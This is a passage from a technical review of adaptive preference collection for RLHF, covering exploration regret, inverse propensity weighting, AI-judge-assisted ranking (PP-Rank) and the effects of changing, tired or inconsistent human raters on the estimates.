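$$R_T=E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a M_a(i_t,j_t)-M_{a_t}(i_t,j_t)\Big).$$

If a rater would give the detailed response 4 points on average and the brief one 3.5, showing the brief one adds half a point to the regret, regardless of the rating it actually receives.

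### Who pays for a worse response

A user with a real question is worse off with a poor answer and may stop visiting the site. A poor answer makes almost no difference to a paid annotator, who takes about as long to read it as a good one and gets the same pay. When the platform uses annotators, its main expense is paying them for each answer they give.

Reducing one of these costs can increase the other. Suppose that all raters have the same expected ratings for two responses, that the ratings differ by $\Delta$ on average, and that the noise has variance $\nu^2$. The platform shows the worse response with a constant probability $p$. After $T$ requests, the estimated difference has a variance of about $\nu^2/(Tp(1-p))$, and the regret is $Tp\Delta$. Their product is

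$$\frac{\nu^2\Delta}{1-p},$$

which doesn't depend on $T$. The next table shows what it takes to reach a standard error of 0.1 when $\nu=1$ and $\Delta=0.5$.

| Chance of showing the worse response | Requests needed | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,111 | 56 |
| 0.01 | 10,101 | 51 |

A platform that pays for each answer should choose the first row, which is a constant $\varepsilon=1$. A public site with plenty of visitors might prefer the second. The platform needs about 100 ratings of the worse response in every case, so the third row takes nine times as many requests and saves hardly any more regret.

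Exploration during annotation can still have other drawbacks. Generating a response is far more expensive with some models than with others, and training a language model on comparisons of poor responses may do little to improve the outputs it now produces.

### The regret of the matrix completion bandit

In the matrix completion bandit, the platform doesn't know in advance which response each rater likes better, so mistaken choices add to the cost of deliberate exploration. Under the conditions of their error bound, Duan and colleagues prove that

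$$R_T\le C\left(\bar m\,r\,T^{1-\gamma}+\bar\nu\,T^{(1+\gamma)/2}\sqrt{r d_1}\,\log^2 d_1\right),$$

where $\bar m$ is the sum of the largest absolute entries of the two tables and $\bar\nu$ is the larger of the two noise levels.

The first term is the loss from exploration. The constant phase lasts for a multiple of $T^{1-\gamma}$ requests, and the exploration probabilities $ct^{-\gamma}$ in the decaying phase also add up to a multiple of $T^{1-\gamma}$. The second term is the loss from choosing the wrong response by mistake. There are at most $T$ such choices, and each loses at most twice the largest error in the tables, which is of order $\sqrt{rd_1/T^{1-\gamma}}$.

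More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. For tables of a fixed size, the two terms have the same power of $T$ when $1-\gamma=(1+\gamma)/2$, so $\gamma=1/3$ and the regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. Eight times as many requests then produce four times the total regret, or half as much per request. The table below leaves out logarithmic factors.

| $\gamma$ | Regret bound | Error of an estimated preference | Requests needed to halve the error |
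|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $T$ | $T^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| 1/4 | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{-3/8}$ | 6.3 times |
| 1/3 | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| 1/2 | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |

Going beyond 1/3 makes both guarantees worse. A large table calls for a smaller value. With the rank held fixed, Duan and colleagues balance the two terms by setting

$$T^{1-3\gamma}=\left(\frac{\bar\nu}{\bar m}\right)^2d_1.$$

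For 1,000 raters who give 49 ratings each, with a noise level of 1 point and $\bar m=4$, this gives $\gamma\approx0.21$. The formula omits unknown constants, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests exploring more when each rater answers few queries.

The platform could get a similar regret bound by exploring only in the first phase and then always choosing the option that looks best. It therefore accepts the regret from later exploration to get confidence intervals rather than to make better choices.

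Duan and colleagues checked the regret rate with 100 simulated runs at each of several values of $T$, from 40,000 to 80,000 for $\gamma=1/3$ and from 20,000 to 60,000 for $\gamma=1/4$. Average regret rose in a straight line when they plotted it against $T^{2/3}$ and $T^{3/4}$ respectively. This is a fairly weak test, because they had set the amount of exploration to grow at those same rates, and $T^{2/3}$ and $T^{3/4}$ look much alike over a two- or threefold range. The runs do show that mistaken choices didn't add regret that grew at a faster rate.

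Duan and colleagues cite a theorem by Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) showing that, in the worst case, no algorithm can have both low regret and precise estimates. The estimation error multiplied by the square root of the regret cannot fall below a constant order. The two-response example has the same trade-off, since its variance multiplied by its regret never falls below $\nu^2\Delta$. For $\gamma$ up to 1/3, the matrix completion bandit's rates match the theorem's limit, up to logarithmic factors.

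### Choosing the most informative query

When regret doesn't matter, a platform can still save money by asking more informative questions. But many rules for choosing those questions involve no randomness, which inverse propensity weighting requires.

PReF, the personalisation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, chooses the pair of responses whose comparison is most uncertain for the new user. Let $\phi$ be the difference between the two responses' features. The method scores a pair by $\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi$, where $H$ adds up the information from earlier answers and a small amount from the penalty on large weights. Suppose there are two features and the user has compared one evenly matched pair, which differed by 1 in the first feature only. That answer contributes 0.25 to $H$. If the penalty contributes 0.1 for each feature, a second pair of the same kind scores $1/0.35$, or 2.9, while a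 pair that differs by 1 in the second feature only scores $1/0.1$, or 10. PReF therefore asks about the second feature next. It also has a language model generate two responses that differ as much as possible in the required direction, so it isn't limited to choosing pairs from a list.

This is an efficient way to learn a user's weights from 10 to 20 answers if the features and the logistic model are right. But every other direction has a propensity of 0, so weighting can't help, and you can't tell from the answers how the model fails elsewhere. With so few answers per person, weighting would add a lot of noise anyway. A platform could instead use a random pair from a fixed list for one question in five, then pool those answers across users to check the model.

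*Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses random exploration for only a limited time. It ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry model in which language model $i$ has the score $x^\top\theta_i$ on a prompt with features $x$. At step $t$ of the first stage, the platform compares a random pair with probability $t^{-\alpha}$. Otherwise it compares the leader, the model with the highest estimated score for that prompt, with a random opponent. In the second stage it always compares the leader with a random opponent, so with five models, each of the four pairs that include the leader has a propensity of 1/4, and the other six have a propensity of 0.

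The method keeps learning about every model because different models lead on different prompts, and the linear formula shares information across prompts. This works only if the formula is correct, since the estimator uses maximum likelihood without propensity weights. Under that assumption, Lu and colleagues prove that the estimates are approximately normal after debiasing and that total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$.

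That grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$, but the two results define regret differently. Lu and colleagues count only the leader's shortfall, although the user also sees an answer from a random opponent. If regret included both answers, it would grow in proportion to $T$, because a random opponent falls short of the best model by about the same amount on average at every step.

In simulations with 500 steps, the method had low regret and low estimation error. Exploring throughout gave the most accurate estimates but more regret, while never exploring did badly on both. Upper confidence bound rules also did worse, because their uncertainty margins were about equally wide for all the models and so had little effect on the choice. Coverage of the 95 per cent intervals approached 95 per cent as data accumulated.

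Lu and colleagues then ranked five older language models on 100 anatomy questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, with GPT-4 as the judge. Regret was again low. But they got the "true" scores by fitting the same statistical model to all the comparisons, so the test couldn't show what happens when that model is wrong.

### Exploring with the language model itself

In RLHF, the language model being trained usually generates the responses, so exploration depends on its own randomness. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that relying on this randomness can fail badly even in VPO, an algorithm designed to explore. VPO favours responses whose rewards might be high given the remaining uncertainty.

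Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the algorithm measures every reward relative to the first response. Until a rater has judged the first response, the other two might be much better, so the algorithm keeps generating them. Raters then compare those two with each other, which provides no information about the first. With probability at least 0.16, the model's performance stays half a point or more below the best possible for $e^{k}/2$ rounds, where $k$ is the largest reward allowed divided by the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For $k=10$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

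In this example, the good response's propensity is never exactly zero, but it can be as low as $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. At that propensity, an answer about the response might never arrive, and one that did would get a weight of 22,000 or more. Inverse propensity weighting therefore needs a minimum propensity high enough to produce answers, and a language model's randomness doesn't guarantee one.

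Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current version of the model with one from the previous version, and updating the reference point each round. For a single prompt, and assuming the Bradley–Terry model is correct, they prove that regret grows at most as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 0.52.

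In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) propose a sampling method for getting more training value from each comparison. They draw half of the pairs from the current model in the ordinary way. For the other half, they draw one response from an optimistic variant, which exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and one from a conservative variant, which partly reverses them. They show theoretically that, under the Bradley–Terry model, fitting the resulting comparisons moves the language model in approximately the direction that most increases the true penalised reward.

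Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward model in place of human raters. When they collected comparisons in large batches, PILAF matched the final reward of the other sampling methods about halfway through training, which reduced annotation and computation by more than 40 per cent. Generating each pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as usual, so the saving is most valuable when people supply the labels. It is unclear how much of the saving would remain with human raters, because the simulated raters all followed a single reward function.

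A platform that uses PILAF can in principle compute the probability of every response it generates, but weights based on whole responses vary widely. If two versions of a model differ by 1 per cent in the probability of each token, always in the same direction, the probabilities of a 200-token response differ by a factor of 7. Propensities are much more manageable when the platform draws from a short list of finished responses.

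### Sampling in proportion to variance

A rule can favour informative comparisons without excluding the rest. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, want to send each prompt to the language model that will answer it best. They estimate the probability $m$ that one model beats another on the prompt, and choose pairs with probabilities proportional to $m(1-m)$, the variance of the comparison's outcome. For three pairs with win rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the propensities are 0.45, 0.38 and 0.16. Always picking the most evenly matched pair would give propensities of 1, 0 and 0.

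With propensity weights and good initial guesses, this rule makes the three estimated win rates equally precise. Uniform sampling would give the same total variance, but more of it would be in the estimate for the closest match, where an error is most likely to change which model looks best.

Roy and colleagues keep every estimated win rate between a small number $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ so that every propensity stays positive. With five models and $\delta=0.05$, even the most one-sided pair has a propensity of at least 0.02. Because the propensities are positive, they can correct their estimates by adding residuals divided by propensities, much as in the matrix completion bandit. Their target is the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score for each prompt, so the correction still works if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

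The performance measure is simple regret, the average shortfall of the final recommendations. It excludes the quality of what raters saw during data collection, which suits paid annotation. Simple regret falls as $T^{-1/2}$, and a lower bound shows that no method can improve on that rate. The proof requires estimates of the win rates whose errors shrink faster than $t^{-1/4}$, a condition many flexible machine-learning methods can meet.

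In simulations of 1,000 comparisons, the rule had much lower regret than uniform sampling when a separate logistic regression estimated each pair's win rate. The gains were often smaller with a joint Bradley–Terry fit. Three other active rules sometimes did worse than uniform sampling under the joint fit, so choosing "informative" queries doesn't always help.

### Using an AI judge to reduce exploration

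AI judges are cheap but may disagree systematically with people. Sargent and colleagues designed Prediction-Powered Ranking (PP-Rank) to gain precision from them without inheriting their biases.

The method starts from a weighted fit to human votes alone. Let $s$ be the list of model scores. For a comparison $a$ between models $j$ and $k$, let $g(a,Y;s)$ be a list with $Y-\sigma(s_j-s_k)$ in the place of model $j$, the negative of that number in the place of model $k$, and zeros elsewhere. The fitted scores solve

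$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g(A_t,Y_t;s)}{\pi_t(A_t)}=0,$$

where $A_t$ is the pair that the platform chose. In words, each model's weighted surprises, its unexpected wins and losses, must cancel out.

PP-Rank adds $N$ prompts that no person has judged. An AI judge gives a predicted preference $f_a(x)$ for every pair $a$ on every prompt $x$. The new equation is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a\lambda_a\,g(a,f_a(\tilde x_i);s)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g(A_t,Y_t;s)-\lambda_{A_t}\,g(A_t,f_{A_t}(X_t);s)}{\pi_t(A_t)}=0.$$

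The first sum uses the judge's predictions for the prompts $\tilde x_i$ that people haven't judged. The second subtracts its predictions for the prompts that people have judged and adds their answers. On average the judge's two contributions cancel, so a biased judge doesn't bias the scores. The numbers $\lambda_a$ control how much the method relies on the judge. Sargent and colleagues estimate them from the data to minimize the total variance of the scores, and they approach zero if the judge is useless. In large samples, adding the judge therefore never increases the total variance.

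For example, suppose that people prefer the first model in a pair 80 per cent of the time on half of the prompts and 20 per cent on the other half, and that a judge predicts exactly those probabilities. A human vote has a variance of 0.25 around the overall win rate of 0.5, but only 0.16 around the judge's predictions. With human votes alone and a propensity of 0.1, the variance per request is $0.25/0.1=2.5$. With the judge and plenty of unjudged prompts, less exploration is needed, because a propensity of 0.064 gives the same variance.

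The debiased estimate in the matrix completion bandit has the same form, but the low-rank table supplies the guess instead of the judge. The proof that the estimate is unbiased holds for any guess made before the rating arrives, so a platform could also use an AI judge's prediction for a particular rater. This would be a new construction, whereas PP-Rank estimates one ranking for everybody. It would help only if the judge could predict how that rater differs from others.

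The theory behind PP-Rank requires prompts and preferences to be independent draws from a fixed population. The platform's choice of pair must not depend on the answer it is about to receive, each pair's propensity must stabilize over time and stay above a fixed minimum, and no model may win every comparison against another. The theory does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be correct.

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank in the simulation they used to compare weighted and unweighted intervals, with the rule that favours pairs among the current top five models. The data came from UltraFeedback-Extended, which has about 64,000 prompts, responses from ten language models and scores from ten AI judges. They averaged the judges' scores to get the predictions. Each trial used 10,000 votes from a reward model and another 30,000 unjudged prompts.

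| Average result | Human votes only, weighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Width of confidence intervals | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Width of the range of possible ranks | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Trials that recovered the exact ranking | 28.6% | 35.7% |

Without the AI judges, matching the narrower intervals would take about 1.5 times as many votes. In a smaller experiment, uniform sampling identified the best model with confidence in 38 per cent of trials. Concentrating on pairs that involved possible winners raised the figure to 52 per cent, and adding the AI judges raised it to 74 per cent. When the judges were used alone, the nominal 90 per cent confidence interval for at least one difference between two models' scores almost never contained the true value.

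The gains may be smaller with real people. The simulated voter declared a tie when the reward scores were close and otherwise always preferred the response with the higher score. Two people, or even the same person on different days, can answer the same question differently, and no judge can predict that part of the variation.

### Turning precision into savings

Sargent and colleagues also devised a way to use the extra precision to make queries cheaper. The platform samples low-cost pairs more often but gives every pair a minimum propensity. As data arrive, it estimates how far it can lower that minimum before an upper bound on PP-Rank's variance exceeds the corresponding bound for human votes alone.

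They tested this on simulated preferences among four models, using real models' prices of $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens. The judge's predictions ranged from the true preference probability for each prompt to an unrelated number. The correlation in the next table is between these predictions and the true probabilities.

| Correlation | Cost saving | Mean squared error relative to human votes alone |
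|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| 0.71 | 14.3% | 1.00 |
| 0.32 | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.00 |

The 53 per cent saving requires a perfect judge of the average preference for each prompt. A judge with a correlation of 0.71 saves only a seventh of the cost. The saving also depends on the models' prices, since avoiding a $40 model saves far more than avoiding a $3 one.

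### Why exploration can't stop altogether

PP-Rank would need no human votes if an AI judge could predict every individual answer perfectly, but in practice people's answers are too noisy for that. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's propensity approaches zero, no regular estimator of its win rate has an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. An estimator is regular if tiny changes in the true win rate don't alter the shape of its error distribution, a property that ordinary confidence intervals rely on.

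The matrix completion bandit has valid intervals even though its propensities approach zero. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which allows slower rates, because the bandit's intervals shrink more slowly than usual. If the propensity at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, the platform collects about $1.5\,T^{2/3}$ answers in $T$ requests, which is 150 answers after 1,000 requests and 15,000 after a million. This 100-fold increase in answers reduces the standard error to a tenth of what it was, whereas at the usual rate the thousandfold increase in requests would have reduced it to about a thirtieth. The error is of order $T^{-1/3}$, as Duan and colleagues' theorem gives for $\gamma=1/3$.

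The impossibility theorem also doesn't conflict with the faster rates that Lu and colleagues obtain after they stop exploring. They assume that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, so comparisons with other models supply the missing information about a pair. The theorem doesn't assume any such link between pairs.

A platform that wants intervals to shrink at the usual rate can keep propensities from decaying below a fixed minimum. Regret then grows in proportion to $T$, but possibly very slowly. If the worse response scores half a point lower on average and appears 2 per cent of the time, exploration adds an average of a hundredth of a point of regret per request.

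## When raters' preferences change or are not stable

The theory behind the matrix completion bandit assumes that each rater's expected rating of each response stays fixed during data collection. Real raters can depart from this in four ways, each of which breaks a different premise of the theory.

| Problem | Example | Premise that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change of view | After months of use, a rater comes to prefer brief replies | The table stays the same throughout |
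| Passing state | A rater gives lower ratings when tired | Errors are independent of one another |
| Carry-over from earlier queries | An average reply looks good after a poor one | An answer depends only on the rater and the current query |
| No settled preference | A rater gives the same greeting 10 points once and 100 another time | The average answer measures something the rater wants |

Changes in the outputs or in who rates them can alter the data even if nobody's preferences change.

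### What the estimate means after a change of view

Let $M_a^{(t)}(i,j)$ be the expected rating at step $t$, and suppose that it changes for reasons unrelated to the platform's queries. The proof that the debiased estimate is unbiased considers one step at a time, so it still works at each step:

$$E[Z_t(i,j)\mid H_{t-1}]=M_a^{(t)}(i,j).$$

Averaging over the $n$ requests of phase two, when exploration decays, gives

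$$E\big[\widetilde M_a(i,j)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{T}M_a^{(t)}(i,j).$$

Before projection, the estimator is therefore unbiased for the average table over phase two. Suppose a rater prefers the detailed response by 1 point ($+1$) during the first half of that phase and the brief one by 1 point ($-1$) during the second. The estimate would then be 0 on average. On the earlier hypothetical platform with 640 ratings per rater, the 95 per cent interval would run from about $-0.5$ to $0.5$, which excludes the rater's true preference in both periods. More data would only narrow the interval around 0. If the change came three-quarters of the way through, the estimate would be $+0.5$, and the platform would recommend the response the rater now likes less.

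Projection can add another error, depending on which factors move. If only the raters' vectors change, the average table is

$$\frac1n\sum_t U_tV^\top=\Big(\frac1n\sum_t U_t\Big)V^\top,$$

which still has rank $r$ at most. The same is true if only the prompts' vectors change, as might happen when a news event alters how everyone reads certain answers. If both change, the average can have a higher rank. Take two raters, two prompts and one factor. For the first 60 per cent of phase two, rater 1 and prompt 1 have the value 1 and the others have 0. For the rest, rater 2 and prompt 2 have the value 1 and the others have 0. Each period's table has rank 1, but their average is

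$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2. The closest rank-1 table keeps the 0.6 and replaces the 0.4 with 0, so projection removes all trace of the second period. With $k$ distinct periods the rank can reach $kr$. A platform could fit more factors to allow for this, but the variance of its estimates would rise roughly in proportion.

In the parking study, Duan and colleagues used only one year of their more than two years of data, because later changes in garage policy and city traffic could have affected occupancy. Shortening the period reduces drift, but a platform with few ratings per person can seldom discard most of them and still have enough data.

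### Slower detection as exploration fades

A change in raters' preferences is hardest to notice when the response that looked worse becomes better, because the platform rarely shows that response. The next table extends the exploration schedule from Duan and colleagues' main simulation, $\varepsilon_t=10\,t^{-1/3}$, past the original 60,000 requests.

| Request number | Chance of showing the response that looks worse | Requests needed for 100 ratings of it |
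|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.18 | 540 |
| 60,000 | 0.13 | 780 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 2,000 |

These waits assume that all raters change their views at the same time. If only one of 1,000 raters changes their view at the millionth request, the platform needs about 2.6 million more requests to collect 100 ratings of the neglected response from that rater.

A decline in the response that looks better appears much sooner in the raw ratings, since the platform shows that response nearly every time. But the fitted tables adjust slowly to either change, because the step size shrinks along with the exploration rate. By the millionth request, an error of the same size moves the tables, on average, a tenth as far per request as it did in the constant phase.

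A permanent floor under the exploration rate stops these delays from growing. A rough calculation shows how high the floor should be. Suppose that two responses differ by half a point, that they swap places once every $L$ requests, and that the platform needs 100 ratings of the neglected one to notice. If it shows that response with constant probability $p$, the delay after each swap costs about $0.5\times100/p$ points, and exploration between swaps costs about $0.5\times pL$. The total is smallest at

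$$p=\frac{10}{\sqrt L}.$$

The minimum exploration rate is 1 per cent if the responses swap every million requests and 5 per cent if they swap every 40,000. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of requests, which no rule can avoid if preferences keep changing unpredictably at a steady rate, because each change takes some ratings to detect. The step size also needs a minimum, or the ratings gathered by exploration will eventually have almost no effect on the tables.

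### Estimating what raters want now

To track changing preferences, each rater can be given a new row every month. If the prompts' factors stay fixed, the enlarged table still has rank $r$ and the existing method applies unchanged, but the estimates become less precise. With 1,000 raters, 1,000 prompts, rank 5 and a year of data, the number of unknowns rises from 10,000 to 65,000. By the earlier variance formula, the interval for one rater and one prompt would widen from ±0.49 points to about ±1.25. If all raters' preferences shift together, a much smaller model can add one shared vector per month to every rater's factors, which takes only 60 extra numbers.

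Another approach is to give old data less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The adapted version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the penalty for a comparison made $k$ time steps ago by $\kappa^k$, where $\kappa$ is slightly below 1. At $\kappa=0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13 steps.

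The debiased matrix estimate can be discounted in the same way, though nobody seems to have studied the combination. If the platform fixes the discount weights in advance, the weighted average of the $Z_t$ is an unbiased estimate of the average table under the same weights. With 100 time steps and $\kappa=0.95$, the preference that flipped from $+1$ to $-1$ halfway would come out at $-0.86$ instead of 0. The discounted data carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted steps, so intervals are about 1.6 times as wide even with constant propensities. Fading exploration widens them further, because the newest ratings, which count most, then have the lowest propensities and the largest inverse weights.

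Son and colleagues prove a regret bound that, for a fixed total amount of drift in preferences, shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons, whereas methods that assume fixed preferences achieve $n^{-1/2}$ when that assumption holds. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. The theorem also requires data from every time step and a known limit on total drift, and a platform would have to guess that limit.

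The experiments on non-stationary DPO used Llama-2-7b with simulated drift. In one, one reward model labelled comparisons up to a change point and another labelled the rest. Non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO at predicting the new preferences, with the largest gaps when the change came late and most preferences had reversed. When the two reward models disagreed on 70 per cent of comparisons or fewer, the methods did about equally well. In another experiment, opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting older comparisons raised accuracy from around 55 per cent to over 60, while adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

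Discounting works when raters' views change drastically, but these tests provide little evidence about the slower shifts one would expect from real raters. In a third set of experiments, Son and colleagues also calculated the discount factor from the date of the change, which a platform wouldn't know. When preferences didn't drift, discounting didn't reduce accuracy.

People can also say what has changed. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe an assistant that has learned that Kate's favourite drink is Coke. It brings her one when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea then. The next day it brings tea, but she now wants coffee. Her words make clear that the first correction concerns a passing state and the second a change of taste, which two low ratings would not show. Liang and colleagues prove that an assistant that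 never receives corrections after acting can keep making mistakes on a constant fraction of tasks, while one that updates after the first error makes about one mistake per change. Their proof assumes that each correction reveals the right action, but a single low rating reveals much less because it may be noise.

### Tired or distressed raters

If a rater's mood or fatigue affects a rating, the estimator returns an average over the states in which that person answered. Inverse propensity weighting gives both responses the same mixture of states. Suppose a rater would score a detailed response and a brief one equally, giving either a 4 when rested in the first half of a session and a 3 when tired in the second. The platform shows the detailed response with probability 0.1 in the first half and 0.9 in the second, and otherwise shows the brief one. The unweighted averages are then 3.1 for the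 detailed response and 3.9 for the brief one, a difference due entirely to timing. With inverse propensity weights, both estimates average 3.5.

Weights don't make the errors independent, however, and the usual intervals assume that they are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how much this could matter when people share working conditions. Suppose that 1,000 raters give one answer each and work in groups of 200, and that answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of their average is then

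$$1+(200-1)\times0.1=20.9$$

times as large as it would be for independent answers. The 1,000 answers carry the information of 48, and a standard interval would need to be 4.6 times as wide. The value 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation among raters of AI outputs.

A shared state can also shift the average preference. In their example, strain affects 20 per cent of answers and, in those answers, raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of reply by 15 percentage points. A preference that would otherwise be 50 per cent becomes 53 per cent, which raises the reply's Bradley–Terry score by 0.12 relative to the alternative. Training can magnify this small change. With a penalty of strength 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained model's odds of giving that reply rather than the alternative rise by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3.

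Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters exposed to distressing material for longer will increasingly favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. They present this as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence for it. The documented psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from choosing between replies. Testing the hypothesis requires records that companies hold. Even without measures of mood, an auditor with rater identifiers and timestamps could check whether choices drift within a session, and whether the drift follows the share of recent prompts that were sensitive. Finding no drift after allowing for topic, model version and changes in instructions would count against the hypothesis.

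There is a good case for including raters' temporary states in the average. People use AI systems when they are tired, hurried or upset, and a system that can't detect someone's state should choose the reply that works best on average across these states. Suppose a person prefers the detailed reply by 1 point when rested and the brief one by 2 points when tired. If they are tired 20 per cent of the time, the detailed reply is better by $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$ points on average, so the system should give it.

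But this argument holds only if raters are in each state about as often as users are. If the same person gives half of their ratings when tired, the average becomes $0.5\times1-0.5\times2=-0.5$, which favours the brief reply. Paid annotators at the end of a long shift of disturbing material are unlikely to be in each state as often as users are. A platform that records session length could reweight the ratings to better reflect ordinary use. If the deployed system can also detect the state, as when Kate mentions that she is sleepy, separate estimates for each state would serve people better than any average.

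Comparison data reflect the average of a rater's choice probabilities, not the average of their scores. If a rater is rested half the time and tired the other half, and the score gap between two outputs is 3 when rested and 1 when tired, the rater picks the better output 84 per cent of the time. A single Bradley–Terry fit to these choices gives a gap of 1.67, below the average gap of 2, so mixing states makes preferences look weaker.

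### Answers that depend on earlier queries

Carry-over between queries is a more serious problem for an adaptive method, because the platform's own choices then affect the answers. Suppose that a rater gives a response 4 points after seeing a poor one and 3 points after seeing a good one. A platform that shows good responses 90 per cent of the time will find an average of 3.1, while one that chooses at random will find 3.5. The estimates differ even though both use correct inverse propensity weights, because the weights adjust for the chance of asking the current query and not for the effect of earlier ones. The target therefore depends on the query rule.

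If only the previous query matters, one can correct for it by weighting sequences of two. To count good and poor predecessors equally, the platform gives each answer the weight

$$\frac{1}{2\,\pi_{t-1}\,\pi_t},$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the propensity of the response this rater saw just before and $\pi_t$ that of the current one. When both are 0.1, the weight is 50 instead of 10, and longer memories would require still larger weights. Reducing the carry-over is usually cheaper. The platform can put unrelated prompts between similar ones, or draw the first few queries of each session uniformly at random and compare those answers with later ones. For the separate effect of which reply appears on the left, it is enough to randomise the positions.

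### Answers without a settled preference

A rater who has no view about two replies still has to choose one. If they choose at random, the estimate of their average answer is correct, and the score gap is 0. A rater who has thought about both replies and found them equally good gets the same score gap.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, and connects this problem to decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found only low correlations between people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Other experiments found that people form some preferences on the spot. A person may also choose A over B but give B the higher rating, so a table of ratings and a table of comparisons could disagree even with unlimited data. Ghafouri and colleagues still expect people to have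 stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where the same participant had rated the same exchange more than once. In 44 cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100, with an average difference of 35. One participant rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to participants having no real preference and 14 to participants forming preferences on the spot. These labels are interpretations, and we can't tell from the 44 cases how common the problem is, because they were picked for having different ratings.

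Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same participant, the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs (20 per cent). Ghafouri and colleagues also report a rate of 56 per cent for the median participant, but this figure appears to come from a larger set of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM's 8,011 opening turns, with up to four replies each, contain up to 48,066 pairs of different models' replies to the same prompt. Much of the larger set may therefore consist of different replies to the same prompt, which participants were expected to rate differently.

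Their other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues paired differently worded prompts that they judged equivalent and compared each person's ratings. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of 281 cases. One participant gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. But these results come from only three pairs of prompts, which a single researcher judged equivalent.

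Removing inconsistent raters seems to reverse the majority's verdict on harm for 11.3 per cent of prompts, not the 18.6 per cent that Ghafouri and colleagues report. They repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 prompts and took a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts (11.3 per cent), and draws from the less consistent half reversed 11 (7.3 per cent). The reported 18.6 per cent looks like the sum of the two. Similarly, the reported shift of 13 points is the difference between the average ratings of the two halves, and dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

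The measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread within random sets of their ratings. Someone who judges each prompt by how dangerous it is, whatever its theme, would score as inconsistent even if they rated each prompt the same way every time they saw it. The finding that people with higher scores on this measure rate prompts as less harmful may be real, but it isn't evidence that their answers are unstable. Li, Mire and colleagues found that predictions were significantly more accurate when tailored to individual raters, which couldn't happen if the answers were mostly random.

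### What repeated queries can show

Few studies have directly tested whether raters repeat their judgements, and those tests have been small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper on how AI systems should use what they remember about people, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had originally called their choice only slightly better. People appear more consistent when they describe text than when they say what they like. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then again later with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

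An agreement rate of 68 per cent can occur without anyone changing their mind. If a person picks the better response with probability $p$ each time, two independent answers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Leaving ties aside, this equals 0.68 at $p=0.8$, so stable Bradley–Terry preferences with a score gap of 1.39 would produce the same rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for some inconsistent answers, since someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts may simply have a weak preference for A. They object that this reading treats a weak preference, no preference and a reaction to irrelevant wording as the same thing.

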